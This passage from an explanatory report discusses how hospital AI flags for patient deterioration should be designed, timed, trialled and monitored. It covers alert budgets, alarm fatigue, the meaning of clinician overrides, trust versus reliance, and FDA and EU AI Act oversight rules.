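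Suppression also depends on detecting what staff have already recognised. The software can check for signs such as a recent visit from the response team, but the record lags behind what staff know. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, propose an intensive care flag that appears when a patient's measurements look worse than the written notes imply, but warn that the team may already be treating the problem and not have written it down yet. Wrongly suppressing a flag is more dangerous than showing an unnecessary one. If the software treats Mrs Hall's whole case as recognised because staff have recognised her pain, it will suppress the flag she needs. Suppression should therefore apply only to the particular problem staff have recognised, and end if the patient gets worse.

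### When staff already know, and when they don't

*Tempo* (2025), a paper on designing prediction tools, describes an earlier version of the Philadelphia sepsis alert that Ginestra and colleagues studied. That version detected patients who already had signs of sepsis, and staff largely saw it as redundant because they were already monitoring or treating most of those patients. The developers then built the second version to predict sepsis before it was obvious. Staff liked it even less, and it changed treatment less often, perhaps because the patients still looked stable and nobody had settled what to do after an alert. A high new-information yield isn't enough either, because a flag can be correct and new but still leave the clinician with nothing useful to do.

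More recent pop-ups have done no better at one Boston hospital. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 15 clinicians who receive them. The clinicians rarely found the sepsis pop-ups accurate or informative, and one said, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." Only four of the 15 answered the general invitation to about 444 colleagues, so people with strong feelings about pop-ups may be over-represented. One clinician wanted the software to suppress low blood pressure warnings when the notes record that a patient's blood pressure is always low.

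Delirium seems to be the reverse case. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model that ran live at a New York hospital. The monthly detection rate rose from 9.2% to 19.6%, even though only 26% of the patients the model flagged had delirium, compared with 37% in the worked example. Staff had apparently been missing many cases, so even an imprecise flag helped them find more. The study compared patients before and after the model went live, and the later patients were somewhat younger, so the flag may not explain the whole increase. The study also did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

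### Working back from the staff's time

Martin-Loeches and Cai propose that the clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. Designers usually work in the opposite order, choosing a threshold from the software's accuracy and then finding out how many alerts it produces. In their illustration, software scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day, which gives 120 chances to raise an alert. An alert rate of 5% produces six alerts a day, and if only 20% are correct, about five of the six are false alarms. A team that will accept two alerts a day, with at least one in three worth acting on, needs an alert rate of at most 1.7% and a positive predictive value of at least 33%. The developers then look for the model with the highest sensitivity within those limits. A unit that fears missing a cardiac arrest might reasonably accept more alerts.

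A budget still leaves open what happens when staff ignore some flags, or check patients the software never flagged. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, worked out the best threshold when both happen. If the software flags too few patients, staff have time left over. If it flags too many, patients at moderate risk take up checks that patients at high risk needed. The share of patients that would just fill the available time is:

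share to flag = (checks available / patients − a) / b

Here a is the chance that staff check a patient without a flag, and b is how much a flag adds to that chance.

Chan and colleagues applied this to a sepsis alert that NewYork-Presbyterian was considering. One physician assistant covers about 200 patients in a shift. A clinician at the hospital helped the researchers estimate that the assistant would check 10% of unflagged patients and 60% of flagged patients. If the assistant has time for 60 checks, the software should flag (60/200 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 40% of patients. With time for 40 checks, it should flag 20%.

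If staff have time for only 20 checks, it is better to flag the 8% of patients with the highest scores, or 16 people, and accept that staff will not reach everyone. The formula gives zero in this case because requests about unflagged patients would already fill the shift, but most of those requests concern people without sepsis, so flagging nobody would waste the software. The general rule is to flag the larger of two shares, the one that fills the shift or the one that makes the average check most worthwhile.

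In simulations based on the hospitals' records, always flagging the top 20% or 40% of patients missed up to 40% of the septic patients whom the assistant could have reached in time. When the assistant could make only 10 to 30 checks, a model with an AUC of 0.806 beat one with an AUC of 0.826 by up to 23%, because it was better at ranking the very sickest patients and the assistant had time to check only those. These results depend on the 10% and 60%, which are estimates, not measurements. Still, the reasoning suggests that a hospital with fewer staff at night shouldn't use the same threshold around the clock.

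An alert budget also needs checking once the software is live. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), a study of warnings about low blood pressure during surgery, points out that a threshold chosen to give a certain alert rate in one set of patients may give a different rate in another. For flags of unusual features, tightening the threshold is also an imprecise way to reduce alerts. In *Conditional outlier detection for clinical alerting* (2026), which covers the heart-surgery alerts that Hauskrecht and colleagues had physicians judge, the alert score distinguished useful alerts from useless ones with an AUC of only 0.64, so a stricter threshold would remove many useful alerts along with the useless ones.

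### The alerts staff already receive

A new flag adds to the alarms clinicians already receive. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* counted 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical, meaning they concerned the equipment rather than the patient. A typical monitor raised 11 to 15 clinical alarms and 34 to 89 technical ones a day. At the two busier hospitals, each nurse faced 17 or 18 alarms an hour.

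Staff answered one class of clinical alarm in a median of 11 seconds, and extra alarms barely slowed them. They took 132 seconds to answer the other class, and slowed by one second for about every five extra alarms per hour. Busy hours bring more alarms and more other work, so the extra alarms may not have caused the delay.

Few alarms in intensive care call for action. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* puts the share at under 23%, and *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites recent estimates that up to 94% need no action. Many stop by themselves. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of the 565,413 alarms from devices that measure pulse and blood oxygen lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised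 Adults* reviewed research on ordinary wards, where patients increasingly wear sensors. Of the 48 studies that looked at alerts, 30 reported negative effects and 14 reported positive ones. Some staff had switched the alarms off.

Pop-ups in the record software have a similar history. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites older research in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. Khan and Schnipper cite a health system where pop-ups appeared 53,106 times a month on the inpatient wards and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or just under five seconds each. That is too short to re-assess a patient, so most of those pop-ups can't have led to a re-assessment. A ten-minute re-assessment for every pop-up would have taken nearly 9,000 hours a month.

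Repeated alerts account for much of the volume. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* found that over half of the sepsis alerts at a children's intensive-care unit between 2019 and 2021 repeated an earlier alert about the same patient. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* describes an older emergency-department pilot that sent a small number of specific messages. It paged doctors when a patient with possible sepsis was missing a particular step, such as a blood culture, and sent 0.79 pages per senior doctor's shift. Most of the 371 pages got no survey response, but 61 of the 70 responses described the pages as helpful.

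### What an override means

Clinicians may override a re-assessment flag and still re-assess the patient, so counting overrides as failures can be badly wrong. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a pop-up that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it in 742 of 1,243 cases (60%). In 283 of those overrides they chose the reason "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", and in 188 they chose "will review chart". If they did what they said, almost two-thirds of the overrides led to the kind of re-assessment a flag is meant to prompt. The doctors may have clicked the most convenient reason, though, so a hospital would have to check whether a second reading followed.

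*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating the override rate as a measure of fatigue, because overrides also result from duplicate messages, known exceptions, bad timing and justified clinical decisions.

Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, looked at why clinicians override. They studied 2,361 pop-ups warning that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of them, a high share for pop-ups. The patient's history made an enormous difference:

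| Patient's last prescription for such a painkiller | Alerts accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| More than 409 days ago | 71% |
| Within 409 days | 25% |

Clinicians overrode alerts more often for patients who set off more of them, but that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for earlier prescriptions and other factors. So fatigue from repeated alerts may not explain the extra overrides. If a patient has taken a painkiller for a year without trouble, the doctor has a reason to ignore the warning, and accepting it would mean reversing a decision someone has already made. The researchers chose the 409-day cut-off because it separated accepted from overridden alerts in their own data, so it would probably work less well elsewhere.

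Repetition may still be harmful, because the study counted alerts per patient, not per doctor, and a doctor can tire of alerts that each concern a different person. A hospital with a high override rate should find out whether its alerts come too often or come after the doctor has decided, because showing fewer alerts won't make them arrive earlier.

### How errors affect trust

A flag can be wrong by appearing when it shouldn't or by failing to appear when it should, and people react differently to the two errors. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley showed this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no help with the gauge. The others heard a voice announce failures, and this aid either was perfect, gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, or had 32 misses in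 80 trials.

When an alarm was real, students responded in 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid and 0.37 seconds with the aid that missed failures. With the aid that gave false alarms, they took 1.69 seconds, longer than students with no aid (0.91 seconds). More than half of that aid's alarms were real, but the students had learned to check the gauge before responding.

Students responded to alarms no more slowly when the aid missed failures, but they stopped trusting its silence, so they kept watching the gauge and steered less well. False alarms had the same effect. Students steered worse even while the voice was silent, although the aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure and they could safely have ignored the gauge.

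One possible reason is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler made this less likely by telling 60 students after every image whether they had been right. The students searched blurred images for a digit, with a red or green cue before each one. They gave weight to the green cues when 95% of the red cues were correct but not when 75% were, although 90% of the green cues were correct in both groups. Making the green cues less accurate had no measurable effect on how students responded to the red ones.

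False alarms don't always do such clear damage. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports driving experiments in which participants ignored the warnings whether or not these were fairly reliable. It also cites earlier studies in which people complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

The clinical evidence is indirect. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with an AI that looks for brain bleeds. 43% agreed that the AI rarely missed important bleeds, but only 19% found the number of false alarms acceptable, and a third thought the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefit. About half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 did when it contradicted their first impression. A flag shown after the first assessment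 will often contradict the clinician, so this result is discouraging, though radiologists may act on a warning they say they don't trust.

Hospital staff may also trust the absence of a flag much more than the students did. In both experiments, half of the trials contained a problem, and the students soon learned about every miss. On a ward, staff can recognise a false flag at the bedside within minutes, while a miss may come to light a day later on somebody else's shift. Problems are also rarer on a ward. The strictest design in the worked example misses half of the unrecognised patients, but only three of the roughly 285 patients who have no flag and whom staff aren't worried about are deteriorating. Because the absence of a flag is correct for 99% of these patients, staff will learn from daily experience to trust software that misses half the patients it is meant to find. Cutting false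 flags makes this worse if it makes the software look more dependable. A hospital should tell staff how many patients the software misses, because they are unlikely to find out for themselves.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards the software, while reliance is how much its output changes what someone does. Dixon and colleagues used "reliance" more narrowly, to mean trusting that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm, and called acting on an alarm "compliance".

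Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), measured trust and reliance separately at Oxford. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images, first by themselves, then at least a day later with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation of that estimate as well. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the model:

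weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model's estimate is 220 and she settles on 213, the weight is (200 − 213) / (200 − 220) = 0.65, which was also the average in the study. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its estimate.

The model's estimates cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident but did not significantly change their trust, reliance or accuracy. Despite the improvement in accuracy, they were less willing to use such software in their own practice at the end than at the start, with average agreement falling from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

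High reliance is not a goal in itself. Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a person moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than the person was, or did not when it was further away. By that standard, about 66% of the estimates made with the model alone were appropriate. Reliance also varied widely between participants. When shown the model's estimate, one participant gave answers within its range 29% of the time, and two always did. The study had only ten participants, and none had trained to judge age by eye, so they had more reason than usual to rely on the model.

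Trust predicts behaviour only loosely in other work too. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on automated advice, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so trust accounted for about 20% of the variation in compliance (0.45 squared).

A hospital that wants to know whether a flag works should therefore look at what clinicians do after seeing it, such as repeating a reading or examining the patient. Surveys of trust are still worth running, because distrust can lead staff to switch a system off. Trust may be lowest where flags matter most. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports that, of 57 clinicians who answered a survey, 75% said they trusted AI for stable ward patients but 47% for deteriorating ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases where trust collapsed after people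 saw the AI make errors, even though it was performing as well as expected.

### The cost of recording a first assessment

Making clinicians record their own view before they see a flag takes time. If each entry costs roughly 57 seconds, the delay in Everett and colleagues' trial, the hospital in the worked example, with suppression and the looser threshold, would pay this:

| Who needs a recorded assessment | Entries a day | Staff time a day | What the request reveals |
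|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient | 300 | 4.8 hours | Nothing |
| Only patients with a flag waiting | 18.6 | 18 minutes | That the software found something |

Asking about every patient would take longer than the 3.1 hours that staff spend on the re-assessments. It would add 68 minutes to the staff time needed per newly found patient, which was 44 minutes before. The entries might also be unreliable. One of Khan and Schnipper's clinicians admitted to clicking through pop-ups when hurrying from patient to patient, and staff who had to fill in a box for each of 300 patients could soon start entering "no change" out of habit.

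Asking for assessments only where a flag is waiting creates far less work, but the request then acts as a flag. Of the 294 patients whom staff have not recognised as deteriorating, six (2%) are deteriorating, compared with 23% of those with a flag waiting. Dr Reyes would soon learn that a request to assess Mrs Hall means something may be wrong, and that no request means the software found nothing.

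Only the flag's content stays hidden. The clinician would know to look carefully but not that the pulse was the reason, so the flag could not narrow her examination, which might be an advantage for a re-assessment flag. But knowing that a flag exists would spoil an experiment that needs a fully independent first view. It also would not help patients without a flag, whom she may now examine less carefully.

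A hospital could make it less obvious which patients the AI has flagged by also asking doctors to assess an equal number of patients chosen at random. The requests would take 35 minutes a day in total, and each would have an even chance of being about a flagged patient. Nobody seems to have tried this on a ward, and doctors may resent writing assessments just to disguise the flags.

For everyday use, it is probably better to rely on something doctors already write. Dr Reyes records a plan for Mrs Hall every morning whether or not there is a flag, so showing the flag when she saves the note takes no extra time and gives her no hint of it beforehand. If she tends to save the note late, she could enter her first impression in a short field at the bedside, and the flag would appear then. That entry would become the opening line of the note, so she would not have to write anything twice.

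## Testing a flag before and after it goes live

Showing Mrs Hall's flag when Dr Reyes saves her note is a reasonable guess that a hospital can test. The easiest tests should come first, because they can stop a bad flag before it affects a patient. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI for gallbladder surgery, recommends a similar order, requiring stronger evidence as the software's output gets closer to an irreversible act.

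| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | How many flags the software raises and how many are correct | What clinicians would do with them |
| Shadow mode | Whether the software works on live data, and how often staff already know | Whether seeing the flag changes care |
| Simulated cases | What clinicians check after a flag, and whether their decisions improve | Whether they would do the same on a busy ward |
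| Randomized trial | Whether the flag improves real decisions and perhaps outcomes | Whether the benefit lasts, or holds elsewhere |
| Monitoring in use | Whether the flag still works as it did in the trial | What would have happened without it |

### Past records and shadow mode

The developers should stop changing the software and then test it on records they did not use to build it, including some from later dates and other hospitals. This test measures the sensitivity, the positive predictive value and the number of flags a day. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, argue that researchers should also judge AI by the decisions it changes. One program they discuss recognised thyroid cancer on ultrasound with an AUC of 0.922, compared with 0.839 for radiologists. The program also reduced biopsies, but only in a simulation.

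Testing on old records can make a useful flag look false. If a doctor noticed a bowel leak early and a surgeon repaired it, the patient may never have gone to intensive care, and an evaluation that counts only transfers will score the flag as an error. Old records can also make the software look faster than it is. A nurse who takes a pulse at six may not enter it until half past seven, but the record will show six o'clock, so the test will use the reading 90 minutes before the live software could have.

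Running the software in shadow mode reveals such delays. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* suggests also using this stage to check whether predicted risks match local outcomes and how the software handles unusable data. To measure the new-information yield, a researcher can ask staff on each shift which patients worry them and why, then compare their answers with the hidden flags. With suppression and the looser threshold, the hospital in the earlier example would produce about 260 flags in two weeks, enough to measure a yield of 23% to within about five percentage points.

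The death of a young adult in Penda's shadow-mode group shows why somebody has to decide, before a test starts, what to do if a hidden flag reveals a patient in danger. A clinician from outside the ward team could read the hidden flags as they appear and step in only for emergencies.

### What to record

The next stage is to have clinicians assess simulated patients. Researchers can show the same simulated patient to many clinicians and include some flags that are wrong or irrelevant. But participants know they are in a study and probably expect to find problems, so they may look harder than they would on a ward.

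Both here and in the later trial, the researchers need five pieces of information about each case. If Dr Reyes acted on Mrs Hall's flag, they might be:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| First assessment | 8:41, pain after surgery, home tomorrow, fairly sure |
| Flag | 8:42, pulse up from 66 to 98, software version 3 |
| What she then checked | 8:44, examined the abdomen, found it tender |
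| Final decision | 8:52, scan today, no discharge |
| Outcome | 11:30, scan shows a leak |

Researchers should record what the clinician checks, how long her review takes and which extra tests she orders. Without a record of what she checked, they can't tell whether she re-examined the patient or changed her plan just because the software seemed to disagree. Experts who don't know whether there was a flag should judge her initial and final decisions by what she could have known at the time, because a patient can do badly even after a sound decision.

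### Two hundred flagged cases

Suppose 20 doctors each assess ten simulated patients, all of whom have a flag. For each patient, the doctor records a first assessment, sees the flag, and then records a final decision.

| | Right after the flag | Wrong after the flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 134 | 6 | 140 |
| Wrong at first | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, a net gain of 12 correct decisions. This net figure includes six patients for whom the doctor abandoned the right plan. A flag that corrected 12 decisions and spoiled none would produce the same 76% and be safer. The researchers should look at each of the six cases, because one serious error, such as cancelling urgent surgery, could outweigh several small corrections.

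The six assessments that went from right to wrong also help predict how the flag would do elsewhere. With the flag, doctors corrected 30% of their wrong assessments (18 of 60) and changed 4.3% of their right ones to wrong (6 of 140). If those rates held on a ward where doctors initially assess 95% of flagged patients correctly, then out of 200 patients, three of the ten wrong assessments would be corrected and about eight of the 190 right ones would become wrong. Accuracy would fall from 95% to about 92%. At these rates, the flag helps only if doctors are initially wrong about more than one flagged patient in eight. A test that uses only difficult cases can therefore make a flag look helpful when it would do harm on an ordinary ward.

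If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time. So the doctors probably improved, but the flag may not be the reason. They also looked at each case twice, and Swiss physicians studied by Mamede and colleagues became more accurate just by returning to a case and reflecting on it. On a real ward, new test results may also arrive between the two looks.

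The test therefore needs a control group that re-assesses its cases without a flag. Suppose this group also assesses 200 cases, starts with 70% accuracy, corrects ten decisions and changes five correct ones to wrong. Its accuracy rises to 72.5%, so the flag accounts for only 3.5 points of the six-point gain. With 200 cases in each group, a difference of 3.5 points could easily be due to chance. The researchers would need about 1,200 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

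If the doctors had seen the flag before their first assessment, nobody could fill in the table of changed decisions. A final accuracy of 76% could mean that the flag led them to correct 18 wrong decisions and reverse six right ones, or to correct 40 and reverse 28. Comparing these doctors with a group that had no flag would show the flag's net effect, but not which decisions it changed.

### A trial that separates the flag from its timing

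Few AI products reach a trial in real care. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three. The search may have missed trials that did not name the product clearly, but the share would still be small.

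Unlike the two-way comparisons described earlier, a trial with three groups can separate the effect of the flag from the effect of its timing:

| Group | Before the first assessment | After the first assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | Nothing | Request to look again |
| Flag before | Flag | Request to look again, with the flag still visible |
| Flag after | Nothing | Request to look again, with the flag |

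Comparing either flag group with the no-flag group shows what the flag adds when shown at that point, and comparing the two flag groups shows whether the timing matters. All three groups record a first assessment and look again, so neither step can explain a difference between the groups. But both steps take time that doctors don't normally spend, so the hospital may want to add a fourth group that works as usual, to find out whether the whole routine is worth having.

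In the no-flag group, the software should run in shadow mode, recording flags without showing them to clinicians, as it did for Penda's comparison clinicians. The researchers can then compare patients with the same flags in both groups. They should also follow patients without flags, in case early flags draw doctors' attention away from them.

A later flag can include newer readings. If the late flag shows Mrs Hall's pulse at nine o'clock and the early one only has readings up to six, the late group might do better only because it has more information. A trial meant to isolate the effect of timing should use the same readings in both flags. A hospital choosing between two working systems could let the late flag use the newer readings, but it shouldn't then attribute the whole difference to timing.

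The software should alert staff at once if a patient in any study group crosses an agreed danger limit. This leaves the most urgent patients out of the comparison, but withholding a warning about them would be hard to justify.

### Randomizing patients, clinicians or wards

The simplest method is to randomize patients, so that a doctor gets flags about some of her patients and not others. But after a few flags about rising pulses, she may start checking the pulse trend in every patient. This effect, which researchers call contamination, improves care for the patients without flags, so the trial underestimates the flag's benefit.

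Randomizing doctors reduces this problem, but doctors share patients. If Dr Reyes has flags and the night doctor doesn't, Mrs Hall is in both groups by the evening, and Dr Reyes can mention the flag at handover. Randomizing whole wards, as in the CONCERN trial, prevents most of this, but one unusual ward can distort the result.

Randomizing doctors or wards also means that the trial needs more cases, because decisions by the same doctor tend to resemble one another:

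effective number of cases = cases / (1 + (cases per doctor − 1) × r)

Here r is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between doctors. If 40 doctors each treat 30 flagged patients and r is 0.05, the 1,200 cases give only as much information as about 490 independent ones (1,200 / 2.45). A longer trial with the same 40 doctors could never exceed the equivalent of 800 independent cases (40 / 0.05), however many patients they treat, so the trial needs more doctors.

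Deaths are rarer than wrong decisions, so a trial that measures deaths has to be even larger. Detecting a fall in deaths from 2% to 1.6% would take about 17,300 patients in each group, and more once the similarity of each doctor's cases is taken into account. The gallbladder review describes the same difficulty with serious bile duct injuries and recommends studies at several hospitals, long follow-up and intermediate outcomes chosen in advance. For flags like Mrs Hall's, an intermediate outcome might be the time from the first abnormal trend to an examination of the abdomen. A shorter time would be encouraging but, like the improvement in recorded decisions in Penda's trial, would not prove that patients benefit.

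### Learning and habituation

A flag's effect on Dr Reyes may be different in her sixth month with it than in her first week. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people had dealt with this kind of change. They define four effects that a trial could measure. Suppose these are the results for four groups of doctors in the sixth month of a trial:

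| Doctors' experience of the flag | Correct decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Got it for the first time this month | 76% |
| Had it from the start | 73% |
| Had it from the start and lost it this month | 67% |

- Immediate effect: 76 − 70 = +6 points, the benefit to a doctor who is new to the flag.
- Habituation effect: 73 − 76 = −3 points, the change that comes from having used it before.
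- Global effect: 73 − 70 = +3 points, the difference between always having the flag and never having it. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- Skilling effect: 67 − 70 = −3 points, a sign that doctors now do worse without the flag than if they had never had it.

An ordinary trial would show only the three-point gain. The hospital would not learn that half of the initial benefit had disappeared, or that its doctors would struggle if the software broke down.

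Wang and Baiocchi point out that an algorithm's benefit can shrink because doctors start following it without thinking or because they start ignoring it. The researchers recommend interviews to find out which. A record of what doctors checked after each flag would also help. An algorithm can also hinder people at first and help them once they have learned to use it. In that case, the researchers suggest a simpler interface or realistic practice before people use it for real decisions.

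To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some clinicians always have the algorithm, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some begin with it and lose it at different times. A trial with five periods needs at least ten clinicians, one for each pattern, and far more for a precise result. Because fewer clinicians contribute to the estimate of the global effect in this design, Wang and Baiocchi suggest an ordinary comparison of clinicians with and without the algorithm when few clinicians are available.

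Randomizing patients can completely hide habituation. In the example above, suppose doctors get flags for half of their patients, and each long-term change is half as large as it would be if they got flags for all of them. They would be right 74.5% of the time with the flag and 68.5% without it. The trial would show a gain of six points, although giving the flag to everyone would produce a gain of three.

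The proposal does not fit a ward perfectly. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm recommends a single decision and doesn't change during the trial, and that clinicians are influenced only by their own past use of it. However, a flag that points out an unusual feature doesn't recommend a decision, and doctors on a ward learn from one another. Staggering the start and end dates by ward would deal with some of that influence, but few hospitals have enough wards to do this.

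### Monitoring the flag in use

A flag that does well in a trial can perform worse later. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists changes in coding practice, laboratory equipment and patients among the causes, and estimates that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch. This suggests that researchers treat launch as the end of the project. It doesn't show that oversight "vanishes" at that point, as Yesil concludes, because 12 studies are few and a hospital may monitor its software without mentioning it in a paper.

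Before launch, the hospital should name a person who is responsible for reviewing the monitoring figures and acting on them, and who can switch the flag off. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for the lack of clear responsibility for tasks such as monitoring and correcting clinical AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends tracking overrides, false positives and patient outcomes, including separate results for different patient groups, and remaining able to return to an earlier version.

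These are some signs that a flag is failing:

| Sign | Likely causes | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians accept nearly every flag | They follow it without checking, or click to make it disappear | Whether they examined the patient, and what they did after wrong flags |
| Clinicians dismiss nearly every flag | Most flags are false or already known, or arrive after the decision | Clinicians' reasons, the new-information yield, and the time from decision to flag |
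| First assessments take only seconds | Clinicians see the entry as an obstacle between them and the flag | How many entries are identical, and whether they match the later notes |
| Staff find fewer problems in patients without a flag | They take the absence of a flag as reassurance | Serious events that no flag preceded |
| The number of flags changes suddenly | New equipment, new coding or a fault in the data | The original readings before and after the change |

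The first sign can be misleading, because a re-assessment flag only prompts the clinician to look again. If doctors re-examine 98% of flagged patients, the flag is working as intended. But if they change the plan for 98% of them when only a third of the flags are correct, they are probably following it blindly. Near-total dismissal can also be misleading, because doctors may have looked again before closing the flag.

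Missed problems are the hardest to monitor. With the stricter threshold in the earlier worked example, reviewing 100 patients with no flag and no staff concern would find only about one who was deteriorating. It is more efficient to review every death, cardiac arrest and unplanned transfer to intensive care that no flag preceded, and check whether staff had recognised the problem in time. Doing the same review in shadow mode provides a baseline. If staff recognised 30 of 50 unflagged problems before launch and only 20 of 50 afterwards, they may be relying on the software to find problems that it misses.

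### US and European rules

In the United States, the rules depend on whether the software counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains which software for health professionals does not. Such software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
- It works with medical information such as diagnoses and individual test results.
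- It supports the professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It lets the professional check the basis for its recommendations independently.

According to the FDA, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the last of these criteria, because the professional probably won't have time to check. The agency links this to automation bias, which it expects time pressure to worsen. Its examples of devices include sepsis alarms and software that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration.

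Mrs Hall's flag is harder to classify. The FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern, but generally not routine vital signs taken at separate encounters. In its examples, software that interprets a daily blood panel and suggests fluids is not a device, but software that estimates the size of a heart attack from several blood tests over 24 hours is. A flag based on six pulse readings over 22 hours could be classified either way. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has also not settled when a decision counts as time-critical. The guidance is not binding, so a developer in doubt should ask the FDA before launch.

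Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. These requirements don't apply yet because they were postponed by an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A flag that counts as both high-risk and a medical device would probably come under the later date.

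Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do and monitor how it works. Article 26 makes the organisation using the system responsible for these overseers' competence, training, authority and support, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*. Developers must also enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this duty because it focuses on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since planted errors still misled the AI-trained physicians in the trial Sánchez describes.

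Both sets of rules rely on a clinician checking the software's output. BMJ Future Health (2026) calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians already short of time can do this. A hospital can test this by recording how long clinicians spend on each flag and what they check.
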